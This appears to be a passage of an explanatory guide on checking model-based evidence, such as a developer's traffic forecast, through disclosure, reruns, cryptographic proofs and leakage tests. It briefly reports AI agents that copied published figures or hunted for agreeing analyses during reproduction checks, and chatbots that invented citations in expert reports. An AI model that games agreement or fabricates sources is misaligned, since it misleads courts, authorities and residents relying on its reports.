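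Oliver gave CLF until 18 December 2026 to comply, but a court can't order anyone to produce a record that doesn't exist. CLF had told Shell in August 2025 that nobody had stored the experimental prompts, and no complete record survives. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerns prompts for selecting documents, not for drafting a report. Lawyers disagree about how widely it should apply. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, criticised the May order for resting on thin precedent. The firm expects broad demands for prompt histories, system instructions and chat logs that nobody kept in ordinary work. It wants courts to distinguish AI use that informs an expert's method from preliminary research the expert discarded.

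The burden of disclosure is a fair concern when an expert has used a chatbot for months on many subjects, but exporting a chat history takes minutes. It is harder to settle who decides which research was preliminary, since a sponsor would naturally put its unfavourable runs in that category. A neutral reviewer could see the whole log and remove what is irrelevant.

Prompts written by lawyers have more protection. In the dispute that Cox describes, prompts that lawyers drafted and no testifying witness used stayed private. Prompts that the lawyers gave investigators or client witnesses to use had to be disclosed once the witnesses testified. A counterparty should therefore ask who ran each prompt as well as who wrote it.

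An expert who doesn't save their prompts can also lose credibility. In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York case described in Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI*, an expert had used a chatbot to double-check a valuation but couldn't recall his prompts or explain the chatbot's sources. The court rejected the valuation as unreliable and speculative, partly for other reasons. By contrast, a federal judge in New York allowed an expert to testify in *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* because he had written his report from long experience and used AI only to confirm it.

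Australia's Federal Court has gone further than the US rules by addressing AI directly. Bacina's *Show Your Work* explains that, since April 2026, the court's practice note has required disclosure whenever someone uses generative AI to summarise or analyse information on which a witness's opinion is based.

### When the sponsor claims a trade secret

Sponsors often refuse to hand over code, claiming it is a trade secret. The claim can be genuine. For example, the depot developer may have licensed its traffic model from a software company that would lose business if a rival got the code. The usual remedy is to limit who sees the material and what they may do with it.

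A *protective order* is a court order that only named people may receive confidential material, and only for use in the case. Rule 26 allows federal judges to issue one for trade secrets. Outside court, a non-disclosure agreement serves much the same purpose, though the parties have to enforce it themselves.

For source code, courts often add a secure review room. Under the model order for patent cases in the Northern District of California, for example, the reviewer reads the code on a computer with no internet connection, in a locked room, and can ask for paper copies of limited portions. Reading the code isn't enough to check a learned model, so the authority should insist that the computer can also run the model and that the reviewer can bring test cases. The sponsor shouldn't be able to see which parts of the code the reviewer looks at.

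If the sponsor won't give the opponent's expert any access, the two sides can jointly appoint an independent reviewer who reads the code and reports only the findings. This protects the sponsor's secret better but leaves the opponent dependent on one person's judgment, so the parties should agree beforehand on the questions the reviewer will answer.

The New York case of the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), though now over, is a good example of what only a code review can find. The city's medical examiner developed FST to estimate how strongly a mixture of DNA pointed to a suspect. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right to Confront Your Accusers*, report that defence teams asked for expert review, even under a protective order, for over five years without success, while the laboratory used FST in more than 1,300 criminal cases. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni,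 ordered the laboratory to show the code to a defence expert, Nathaniel Adams.

Adams found a function that the laboratory hadn't disclosed. DNA analysts compare people at fixed locations in the genome, and at some locations the variants in a mixture are so common that almost anyone could have contributed them. FST dropped a location from the calculation when the combined frequency of the variants there reached a set threshold. A location where nearly everyone fits does little to identify a contributor, but it can help to clear someone who fits badly, and FST discarded that evidence.

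Matthews and colleagues later measured the effect on samples from the laboratory's own validation study. The function took effect in 104 of 439 samples (24%) and shifted results towards wrongly including people whose DNA wasn't in the sample. The laboratory defended its software but replaced it in 2017. That year Caproni lifted the protective order at the request of the news organisation ProPublica, which made the code public.

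The laboratory's published description of its method left out the function. This is the main reason to ask for code even when the documentation looks complete. A depot model might contain a similar line that discards any simulated hour in which the queue is longer than the road. The modeller may have added it to stop the program crashing, but it would remove exactly the hours residents care about.

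Sponsors also argue that reviewing the code is impractical. In *State v. Pickett*, a 2021 case in New Jersey, the maker of another DNA program, TrueAllele, pointed out that the program had about 170,000 lines, which would take a reviewer eight and a half years at ten lines an hour. The appeals court still ordered access, under a protective order. A reviewer doesn't have to read every line to find a function that drops data, and AI agents can now search a program of that size quickly.

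Using an agent to review confidential files can breach the terms on which they were shared. On 2 December 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Kansas, Jennifer Wieland, ruled against Alan Tillman, who was defending himself in a trademark case brought by Airbnb. He had given OpenAI's Codex agent access to a folder of Airbnb's confidential files. The protective order required him to certify in writing first that the tool met safeguards on deletion, access and security. Tillman argued that he had uploaded nothing, because the files stayed on his own drive. Wieland held that giving the agent access counted as submitting the files to it (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). A counterparty that plans to use AI to review a sponsor's code should therefore settle which tools it may use before signing anything, and could ask the sponsor to install one in the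 review room.

### What competition authorities ask of merging firms

Competition authorities have long experience of checking models from interested parties. Firms that want to merge often hire economists to show that prices won't rise, and the authority has to decide whether to believe them, usually by a fixed deadline.

In *Best Practices for the Submission of Economic Evidence* (2011), the European Commission's competition department says that a firm submitting an economic model should state the question the model answers, describe where the data came from and how it cleaned them, and justify its choice of method. The firm should also report how the results change under other reasonable assumptions, and provide the data and code so that the Commission's economists can replicate the work. If a submission falls short, the Commission may give it less weight or disregard it. Britain's Competition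 and Markets Authority uses similar guidance from its predecessor, and economists at the US Federal Trade Commission ask for much the same material.

These documents are guidance, but the Commission also has legal powers to demand information from merging firms and to fine those that supply incorrect or misleading answers. In 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for giving incorrect or misleading information during the review of its purchase of WhatsApp. A town planning authority has no comparable powers, though it may be able to make a false statement in an application a ground for revoking the permit.

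The same principle applies to the Commission's own models. In 2013 it blocked the delivery company UPS from buying its rival TNT Express, relying partly on a statistical model of how the merger would affect prices. It had discussed earlier versions of the model with UPS but didn't show the company the final one. The EU's General Court annulled the decision for that reason in 2017, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2019, but by then FedEx had bought TNT. If the depot authority commissions its own traffic model and rejects the permit because of it, the authority should give the developer the same files it would have demanded from the developer.

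Merger cases also involve confidential data from competitors, which the Commission can't freely pass on. It sometimes sets up a *data room*, where a firm's outside lawyers and economists can work with the data on the Commission's computers. They aren't allowed to tell their client what they saw, and the Commission checks their notes for confidential information before they leave.

A planning authority could copy the basic arrangement in a page of published rules. Any applicant that relies on a model would have to submit its data, code, settings and run log, or the authority would give the model little weight. This works best if the authority adopts the rules before the depot application arrives, so that the developer can't complain of being singled out. Applicants will also know from the start that they need to keep their records.

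### Asking without a legal right to the files

A resident, buyer or negotiator usually can't compel a sponsor to reveal anything, but they have something the sponsor wants, such as a signature, a payment or an end to their objections.

A negotiator can make access a condition of discussing the result. If residents near the depot are negotiating over money for traffic calming and the developer opens with the 9-second forecast, they can decline to discuss that figure until their engineer has the counts, the settings and the run log, while continuing to talk about noise and working hours. A buyer can put the request in the tender, while several suppliers are still competing. Negotiators and buyers can also ask for a signed statement that the log includes every run, with compensation if it does not.

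Residents can also use public-records law, but it generally covers only records that a public body holds. If the developer kept the traffic model on its own computers and sent the town a PDF, the town can release only the PDF. Residents should therefore press the authority to request the underlying files from the developer. They can then ask the authority for those files, though most laws let it withhold trade secrets. US federal agencies, for example, can withhold confidential commercial information obtained from a company. In England, data on a depot's traffic may count as environmental information, in which case the authority has to weigh commercial confidentiality against the public interest.

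It is uncertain whether freedom-of-information laws cover AI prompts. Swift writes that requests for prompts are untested, largely because nobody has tried. Swift discusses a report on Australia's welfare compliance system, for which the government paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000. An academic found that the report cited papers that don't exist. Deloitte repaid the last instalment and disclosed in a revised version that it had used GPT-4o in the drafting, but the prompts have never been made public. A government department can avoid the uncertainty about the law by requiring in the contract that consultants deliver their prompts and logs with the report.

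If the sponsor still refuses, the counterparty can infer that the withheld material would probably weaken the sponsor's case, as the theory of persuasion games suggests. The inference is stronger when the request would have been easy to meet and the counterparty has already offered to protect any secrets. A software licence may prevent a developer from releasing source code, but that doesn't excuse withholding five days of vehicle counts from a public road, where residents can count the traffic themselves.

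## Running the model again

Once the planning authority has the developer's files, its engineer can run the depot model and see whether it gives 9 seconds. Researchers call getting the same result from the same data and code *reproduction*. A figure that nobody can reproduce isn't worth testing further, but reproducing it doesn't show that the forecast is accurate. That takes a comparison with real queues.

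| What the engineer does | What success shows | What failure may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Recreates the developer's software and runs the code | The files are complete | A file or a software library is missing |
| Repeats the run with the developer's seed and compares the results within an agreed tolerance | These files and this seed produce the reported figure | The developer sent a different version, edited the figure by hand or used hardware that rounds differently |
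| Runs the model with new seeds | The reported figure is typical | The reported run was unusual |
| Writes the key step again without looking at the code | The code does what the report describes | One of the programs has a mistake, or the original contains a step the report leaves out |

A new version of a software library may change a default setting, and the engineer would then be running a slightly different model. The developer can prevent most such differences by supplying a *container*, a file that recreates the same software on another computer.

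With the same seed, software and hardware, a traffic model should normally give the same answer to the last decimal. On a different chip the decimals may differ, so the two sides need to agree before the rerun how big a difference counts as a failure. Otherwise the developer may argue afterwards that 10.5 is close enough to 9. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tested published research and decided in advance to accept results within 15% of the original as approximately reproduced. For the depot, a margin of half a second would be better than a percentage, because 15% above a forecast of 14 seconds is 16.1 seconds, which is over the permit limit.

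The key step in the depot model turns traffic counts and lorry numbers into delay. The engineer should write new code for this step from the report's description, or train a new model on the same past records. Rerunning the original code would repeat any mistake in it, such as a line that drops the longest queues.

### How often reruns succeed

A failed rerun doesn't show that the sponsor was dishonest, since many published results fail too. Miske and colleagues sampled 600 social science papers from 2009 to 2018 and found shared data for only 144, plus original source data for another 38. Of the 143 papers they could assess, 53.6% reproduced precisely and 73.5% at least approximately.

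Reruns succeeded much more often when researchers had shared both their data and their code. In the accepted manuscript, which has slightly different totals, Miske and colleagues report at least approximate success for 88% of papers with both, 73% with data alone, and 38% when analysts had to rebuild the dataset from its sources. If the developer supplies all its data and code and the rerun still doesn't match, that is unusual and the developer should explain it. If the engineer had to rebuild the model from a two-page description, the mismatch may come from the description.

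Reproducing published research used to take many people. One project needed 347 researchers to reproduce 110 social science papers, according to *PaperRepro* (2026). AI agents can now do much of the work. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the files from 54 papers. They chose results that people had already reproduced, plus ten that nobody could reproduce because data or code were missing. Anthropic's Claude Code got 93.4% of the results right, and every result right for 78.0% of the papers. OpenAI's Codex scored 62.1% and 35.8%. It often failed because it couldn't handle missing libraries or file paths that existed only on the original author's computer. Both companies have since released stronger models.

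The agents became less reliable as checkers when they could read the published paper. Both correctly identified all ten impossible tasks without it, but with it Claude Code's accuracy on those tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%, because the agents tended to copy the number printed in the paper. Alizadeh and colleagues also found that a prompt stressing agreement with the published result could lead agents to search for an analysis that matched. The authority should therefore give an agent the depot files without the 9-second report, and compare the two figures itself.

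A result can be wrong even if running the model again reproduces it exactly. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes attempts to confirm 274 published claims with independent evidence. The attempts produced a statistically significant result in the original direction for only 151 claims (55.1%).

### Twenty new seeds

Suppose the developer's seed gives 9 seconds again. The engineer then runs the depot model with twenty new seeds and gets an average of 12 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.6 seconds. The model's true average is probably within about 0.75 seconds of 12, so the reported 9 seconds isn't typical.

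If the results are normally distributed, the lowest of twenty runs will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations below the mean. Here that is 12 − 1.87 × 1.6, or 9 seconds, the figure the developer showed. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) uses the term *seed hacking* for selecting the few seeds that make a method look better than it is.

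The match with twenty runs doesn't show how many runs the developer made. The expected lowest result is 9.5 seconds with ten runs and 8.4 with fifty, so a reported 9 fits either number fairly well. It could also come from a single run, which has about a 3% chance of giving 9 seconds or less. If 33 honest developers each ran the model once, about one of them would get a result this low.

The authority can still work out how much the result should change its view. The lowest of twenty runs has about a 45% chance of rounding to 9, and a single run has about a 4.5% chance, so the result is about ten times as likely if the developer ran the model twenty times and reported the lowest figure. If the authority believed beforehand that one developer in five does this and the rest run the model once, it should now put the chance that this developer did so at about 72%. If it started from one in twenty,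 it should end at about 35%. Either probability is enough to justify asking for the run log and the computing bill, but not an accusation.

An unusual seed such as 7316 may be a hint that the developer tried several, because programmers often type 1 or 42 out of habit, though some software takes its seed from the clock. The developer may also have had a good reason to choose among seeds. A learned traffic model can have one seed for training and another for the random arrival of vehicles. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) counts it as safe to try several training seeds and keep the model that does best on data set aside for that purpose. By contrast, keeping the arrival seed that gives the shortest queue does not make the forecast more accurate.

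The authority can recheck the claim without settling what the developer did, by replacing 9 seconds with the average, 12. That is still below the limit of 15, but if the model's errors have a standard deviation of 4 seconds, the chance of exceeding the limit rises from about 7% to about 23%. This is more than the 10% allowed in the written claim, so the claim now fails.

### Why AI answers may not repeat

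The seed test works because the traffic model gives the same result whenever someone uses the same seed. Many language models don't do this. Suppose the developer's figure of 40 lorries an hour came from a chatbot using reports on similar depots. The engineer could enter the same prompt and get 55.

Answers differ between runs partly by design. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually drawing each at random from a list of likely candidates. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is, and at zero the model always takes the most likely token. In tests reported in *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), almost every run at a temperature of 0.7 produced a new answer. At zero, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini still gave distinct answers in about 24% of runs, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%. Users can't control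 the temperature of some newer models. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), Microsoft lists the setting as unsupported for the reasoning models it hosts, and users can set it for DeepSeek's reasoning model but it has no effect.

The variation that remains at temperature zero comes mostly from rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits stores the sum of 1,230 and 23.4 as 1,250, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. AI companies process users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The answer to one person's question can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

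Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the open model Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers when asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". When the researchers made the chips add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of this fix took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software.

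A tiny rounding difference can lead to a large difference in the output if the model reasons at length, because each token depends on those before it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the type or number of graphics chips was enough to alter a reasoning model's chain of thought and affect its accuracy.

The model may also no longer be available. OpenAI will shut down its GPT-5 and o3 models on 11 December 2026. It normally gives at least six months' notice, but may give only two weeks for a preview model, and a planning appeal can easily last longer than six months. Customers can sometimes pay for continued access. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) describes a robustness check that had to use a successor model because Google had withdrawn the original in March.

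A change to a model is harder to notice when the company keeps the model's name. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 commercial *endpoints*, the addresses to which customers' software sends its requests. They recorded the probabilities each model gave for the first token of its reply and looked for sudden shifts. In just over four months they found 37 likely changes on 29 endpoints. The method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, but it needs the probabilities, which many endpoints don't return. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a test that needs only the models' answers. An authority could start monitoring on the day it receives a report, but would miss any earlier change.

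These changes can change a figure considerably. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) repeated the same numerical prediction task on OpenAI models over 18 months, and GPT-4o's typical error varied by as much as 43% from its average, which the paper attributes to a single update. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), the web version of xAI's Grok 4 gave the same piece of pseudo-science scores from 10 to 92, averaging 33. Two weeks later, with no announced change of version, the scores were all between 70 and 75, while those from the version that software developers use hadn't changed.

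The authority can't expect an exact repeat from a chatbot, so it should ask for three other things:

- **Stored outputs.** The chat logs already on the request list should keep every answer exactly as it arrived, with the model identifier that the provider sent back. *Specification Before Generation* (2026) recorded that identifier for each of its 500 outputs.
- **Open weights.** If the developer uses a model that anyone can download, the authority can run the same file years later. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* suggests frozen open models for regulatory submissions for this reason. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes free software that gives such a model the same answer every time.
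- **Repeated runs.** A single answer says little about what the model usually gives. If the authority asks the lorry question fifty times, and most answers fall between 55 and 70 while only two are 40 or lower, the developer's 40 was unusual. The cost is rarely an obstacle, since the 500 outputs in *Specification Before Generation* cost less than $20 in total.

Stored outputs have an obvious weakness, which is that the developer could have edited them. Several techniques can make that harder.

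### Proof that a run took place

The technique that takes the least work is the *hash*, a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same string. The developer can send the authority a hash of its model, data and settings in March without revealing any of them. When it hands over the files in June, the authority computes the hash again. If the two hashes match, the files are the ones the developer had in March. The check takes seconds on an ordinary computer, but it doesn't show that the developer ever ran those files.

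A developer can commit to a run as well as a file. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the operator of a language model hashes every intermediate value in the calculation, then reveals a few, chosen at random, for the other side to check. The hashing took 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion *parameters* (individual weights). The check is statistical, so it is likely to catch a substituted model but offers no mathematical guarantee.

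Trusted hardware can tie an output to a particular program. The chip maker builds a secret signing key into each processor. The processor loads the program into protected memory, which the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. It hashes what it loaded and signs that hash, along with a hash of the output if the software supplies one. The authority checks the signature against the maker's public key. A valid signature certifies that a genuine chip ran the program with that hash and returned that output. The extra cost is small. Phala's *Gemma 4 31B* (2026) lists an open Google model on such hardware, with a signed receipt, for $0.46 per million output tokens.

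The authority still has to trust the chip maker. The guarantee depends on the maker's master keys, its built-in software and the chip's resistance to leaking secrets (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the declared protection of Nvidia's H100 chip doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. The developer should therefore rent the machine from a cloud company rather than use one in its own office.

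A *zero-knowledge proof* relies on mathematics rather than trust in the chip maker. It shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret parts, so it could help when the developer refuses to release the model's weights. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain that the developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, much like a hash. It then writes the whole calculation as a set of equations and proves that it knows values for every intermediate step that satisfy all the equations.

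The authority doesn't have to check each equation. Much of a neural network's computation consists of long sums, and a method called *sumcheck* can test a claim about a sum of a million terms in about 20 short rounds. The checker supplies a random number in each round, and a false claim has almost no chance of passing them all. The finished proof takes between milliseconds and a few seconds to check, and it shows that the committed model gave this output for this input.

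Producing the proof used to be very slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, so an answer of 500 tokens would have taken 15 days. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which it describes in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that it proves 110 tokens a second on a single H100 chip for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. At that speed an answer of that length takes about 5 seconds. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that proving is still 70 to 95 times as expensive as running the model.

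A learned traffic model would probably be much smaller than a language model, and a run of it would probably take less computation to prove. Xia and colleagues list a system that proves a run of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in 21.8 seconds on an ordinary server processor. Someone would first have to rewrite the traffic model in a form the proof system accepts, and few traffic engineers could do that.

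Most proof systems use a whole-number version of the model, and Song notes that its output can differ from the original's. Song's own system leaves the original model unchanged and checks random samples of its calculation, but at the default setting an operator could skip just under half of the work in any category and still pass. *Sable* (2026) reproduces the rounding of open models exactly, but doesn't yet hide the weights.

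None of these techniques shows that a forecast is right. A proof covers only the calculation, so the developer could attach a valid one to a run that used holiday traffic counts and half the true number of lorries. Nor would a proof reveal that the developer had run the model twenty times and submitted the lowest result, since that run is genuine and can be proved as easily as the others. Song acknowledges that *FlashProve-Next* doesn't prevent an operator from trying different random numbers until the output suits them.

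The authority can prevent the developer from picking a favourable seed by choosing the seeds itself after the model is fixed. The developer first lodges a hash of the finished model, data and settings. The authority then chooses twenty seeds, perhaps from the next lottery draw, and the developer must report the average of all twenty runs. This costs almost nothing and needs no special hardware. The developer could still have tried many versions of the model before lodging the hash, and the authority can investigate this only by testing other reasonable modelling choices itself.

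## Checking the data and the record of accuracy

The authority's engineer now knows what the depot model forecasts, but still has to check its inputs and *validate* it, which means comparing a model's output with what actually happened.

### Following records back to their source

The engineer should draw a random sample of records and follow each one back to the person or machine that first made it. For the invented depot, a record might be the number of lorries that left one of the developer's existing depots on a particular evening, and the source would be the gate log. If the file holds 600 records and a random 30 all match their sources, the share of wrong records is probably below 10%. Sixty clean records would bring that down to 5%. (The rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of records checked, which gives a limit with about 95% confidence.)

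Auditors trace figures from the file to the gate log to find any that were altered or invented, and they check the evenings in the gate log against the file to find any that were left out.

The next step is to recalculate the totals. Suppose the developer's figure of 40 lorries an hour is the average for six existing depots, which sent out 22, 28, 35, 41, 52 and 62. The average is correct, but if the six depots have an average floor area of 8,000 square metres and the new one will have 12,000, the same rate per square metre gives 60 lorries an hour.

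The engineer should then go through the developer's list of exclusions. Suppose it includes two more depots, marked "atypical", which sent out 92 and 98 lorries. Putting them back raises the average from 40 to about 54. They may be atypical, for example because they serve a port. The engineer can test the reason by checking whether the modeller also applied it to quiet depots. If the modeller excluded the two because they had been open for less than a year, no depot that new should remain among the six.

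An independent source can reveal errors that affect the whole file. The highway authority may have a permanent counter further along the road, and bus companies record how long their vehicles take to pass the junction. A resident with a video camera can check an hour of the developer's counts for free.

An accurate traffic count can still understate demand. A counter at the stop line records only the vehicles that get through the junction. If it counts 2,400 in an hour while the queue grows by 100, then 2,500 vehicles arrived, and a model that treats 2,400 as the demand will forecast too little delay. The engineer should find out where the counter was and how long the queue was at the start and end of the hour.

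If the model is machine-learned, the engineer should also compare its training records with the case at hand. Suppose the depot model was trained on 60 junctions, the busiest of which carried 2,200 vehicles in the peak hour, and the junction near the depot already carries 2,400. The training records contain nothing this close to capacity, where delay climbs fastest, but the model will still return a figure, probably without any warning.

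Each input can be within the range of the training records even though the combination isn't. For example, the records may include busy junctions and junctions with many lorries, but no busy junctions with many lorries. The engineer can ask the developer for the ten training records most like the depot junction in traffic, lorry share and layout. If those look very different from it, the forecast is an extrapolation. If they look similar, the engineer can check how accurate the model was on them.

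### Opening every cited source

Sponsors also rely on published studies, and AI tools sometimes invent references, so a counterparty should open every source a report cites. In *LeDoux v. Outliers* (some accounts spell it LeDouxx), JoAnn LeDoux sued a seller of nootropics, products meant to improve mental performance, in the federal court in Tacoma, Washington. According to NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations*, the court excluded her expert's report on 18 August 2026 because it cited academic articles that AI had made up. The court found that these citations made the expert's opinions inherently unreliable. LeDoux then lacked the evidence to go to trial, and the court dismissed her claims for good. Her lawyer conceded that she had helped prepare the expert reports and that two AI tools had produced the false citations. The experts apparently hadn't checked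 them.

Invented references can also get into a careful person's work. In 2024 Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor, wrote a declaration for the state of Minnesota, which was defending a law on election deepfakes. Dechert (2024) explains that he asked GPT-4o to turn his bullet points into paragraphs, having put "[cite]" wherever he meant to add a reference later. The model replaced these placeholders with references, two of them to studies that don't exist, and Hancock didn't notice. He admitted the errors and asked to correct them. Dyer, Karim and Park (2025) report in *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* that the court credited him for that but still excluded his declaration in January 2025.

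Checking that a source exists takes a minute or two. The engineer should then find the figure in it and read what was measured, because a real source may not measure what the forecast needs. If the depot report cites a survey for its 40 lorries an hour, the survey may give 40 as an average over the whole day. An AI agent can do the first search, and a person should read the sources behind the figures that matter most. An invented reference shows that nobody read that source, which gives the authority more reason to check the other inputs itself, though the forecast may still be right.

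### Eight kinds of leakage

Sponsors often report how accurate a model was on past cases, and leakage can inflate that record.

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collects 20 reviews from 17 scientific fields, which together found errors in 329 papers. Every review reported leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan call their count a lower bound because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code.

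Kapoor and Narayanan also examined civil war forecasting. Political scientists had reported that complex machine-learned models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Every such paper they reviewed had leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test records together. Another used inputs that were close to restatements of the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, none of which could have been found by reading the papers, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression.

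The table applies their eight types of leakage to the depot model.

| Type | How it could happen with the depot model | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| No separate test data | The modeller measures accuracy on the records the model learned from | Try the model on junctions the modeller has never had data for |
| Preparing all the data together | The modeller fills gaps in the training counts with averages that include the test records | Split the data first, then repeat the preparation using the training part alone |
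| Choosing inputs with all the data | The modeller tries 200 possible inputs on every record and keeps the ten that predict best | Choose the inputs again from the training part alone |
| Duplicates | The same evening appears in both parts under different file names | Search for identical and nearly identical rows |
| Inputs that give away the answer | The inputs include the length of the green light, which the signals had extended because of the queue | Ask whether anyone could know each input before the depot opens, then remove the doubtful ones and rerun |
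| Test data from before the training data | The model learns from 2025 and "forecasts" 2023 | Train on the early years and test on the later ones |
| Related records in both parts | The model learns from a junction's Mondays, and the modeller tests it on the same junction's Tuesdays | Keep all of a junction's records in one part |
| Unrepresentative test data | The modeller tests only on small-town junctions or drops the difficult ones | Compare the list of test junctions with the junction at issue |

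Related records are probably the most likely problem here. Queues at one junction are much the same on Monday and Tuesday, so a model trained on Monday's queues can predict Tuesday's well without having learned anything about depots. Suppose its average error is 1.2 seconds when the modeller splits the data by day and 3.0 seconds when the engineer splits it by junction. The authority needs the 3.0-second figure, because the model has no records of the new junction with a depot beside it.

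The engineer can check for two of these problems by shuffling the measured delays among the records and repeating the modeller's whole procedure. Shuffling leaves no real relationship between the inputs and the delays, so the model shouldn't do better than always guessing the average delay. If it does, the modeller either had no separate test data or used all the data, including the test data, to choose the inputs. Shuffling won't expose an input that gives away the answer, because it also breaks the link between that input and the delay.

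### Backtests of language models

A *backtest* tests a forecasting method on past events whose outcomes are known. Backtesting a language model is especially difficult because its training data may include reports of the outcomes. In the depot case, this problem would arise if the developer got its lorry estimate from a chatbot and defended it by showing that the chatbot gave the right numbers for ten depots that opened in 2024.

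Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several faults in such tests. One is that some questions give away their answers. In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who gets that question in 2025, and knows that the testers already have the answer, can infer that it is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another had a similar fault. To avoid it, testers should use only questions whose answer they could confirm by now, whatever it turned out to be.

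Limiting a web search to pages from before a certain date doesn't reliably keep out later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got results about US politics, although the date had no such meaning until the Capitol riot of 2021. Sites update old pages without changing the date on them, and search engines rank old pages partly by what became important later.

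A model's training data may include material from after its official *cutoff*, the date when the data is supposed to end. GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023 and responded that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the date and place. This may have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October. The model's release date is a safer limit for its training data, since most companies don't change a model's weights after releasing it under a given version name.

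Testers usually look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this comparison is uninformative. They gave five leading models only questions whose answers emerged after the models' cutoffs, so none could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. A model's knowledge goes out of date, so it has a legitimate advantage on events soon after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie prove that backtest scores alone can't separate this advantage from leakage, however many questions the testers use.

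Even partial leakage can improve a score a great deal. The *Brier score* is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose that without leakage a model would have given a 60% probability to an event that later happened, for a score of 0.16. If partial leakage moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 80%, the score falls to 0.04, a quarter of what it was.

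Zhang and Stadie offer two ways to measure leakage. The first compares a model's error on events on either side of its training cutoff. The value of legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, but memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in error there suggests leakage. The second adds a comparison model with an earlier cutoff, whose training data can't include any of the outcomes. If the sponsor's model scores 0.05 worse on questions after its cutoff than on those before it, and the comparison model scores 0.03 worse across the same two sets of questions, leakage accounts for about 0.02. This works only if the comparison model's knowledge goes out of date in much the same way. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage around the cutoffs they tested in five models whose before-and-after scores had looked suspicious.

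Ten depots are too few for either method. The authority can instead ask the chatbot about depots that opened well after its release, with web search turned off. It can also check the chat logs for searches that make sense only in hindsight. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, checked a sample of one model's queries for such searches and found none. Investors have long had the same problem when testing trading strategies. *The New Quant* (2025) recommends that they use only text published before each test period, leave a gap between the training and test periods, and repeat the test on successively later periods.

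The cleanest test is a forecast of something that hasn't happened yet. If a warehouse will open near another junction next month, the developer can give the authority its forecast of the delay now, and the engineer can time the queues after the warehouse opens.

### How AI forecasters compare with people in late 2026

A sponsor may argue that AI now forecasts as well as the best people, which is true for ordinary questions about world events. Earlier papers based the same claim on backtests, and *AI forecasting in 2026* gives leakage as one reason to distrust them. The 2026 results come from questions whose answers nobody knew when the forecasts were made.

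In July several AI systems were statistically level with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In September an AI won one of the forecasting website Metaculus's seasonal cups for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points a question this summer, a difference that could easily be due to chance, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

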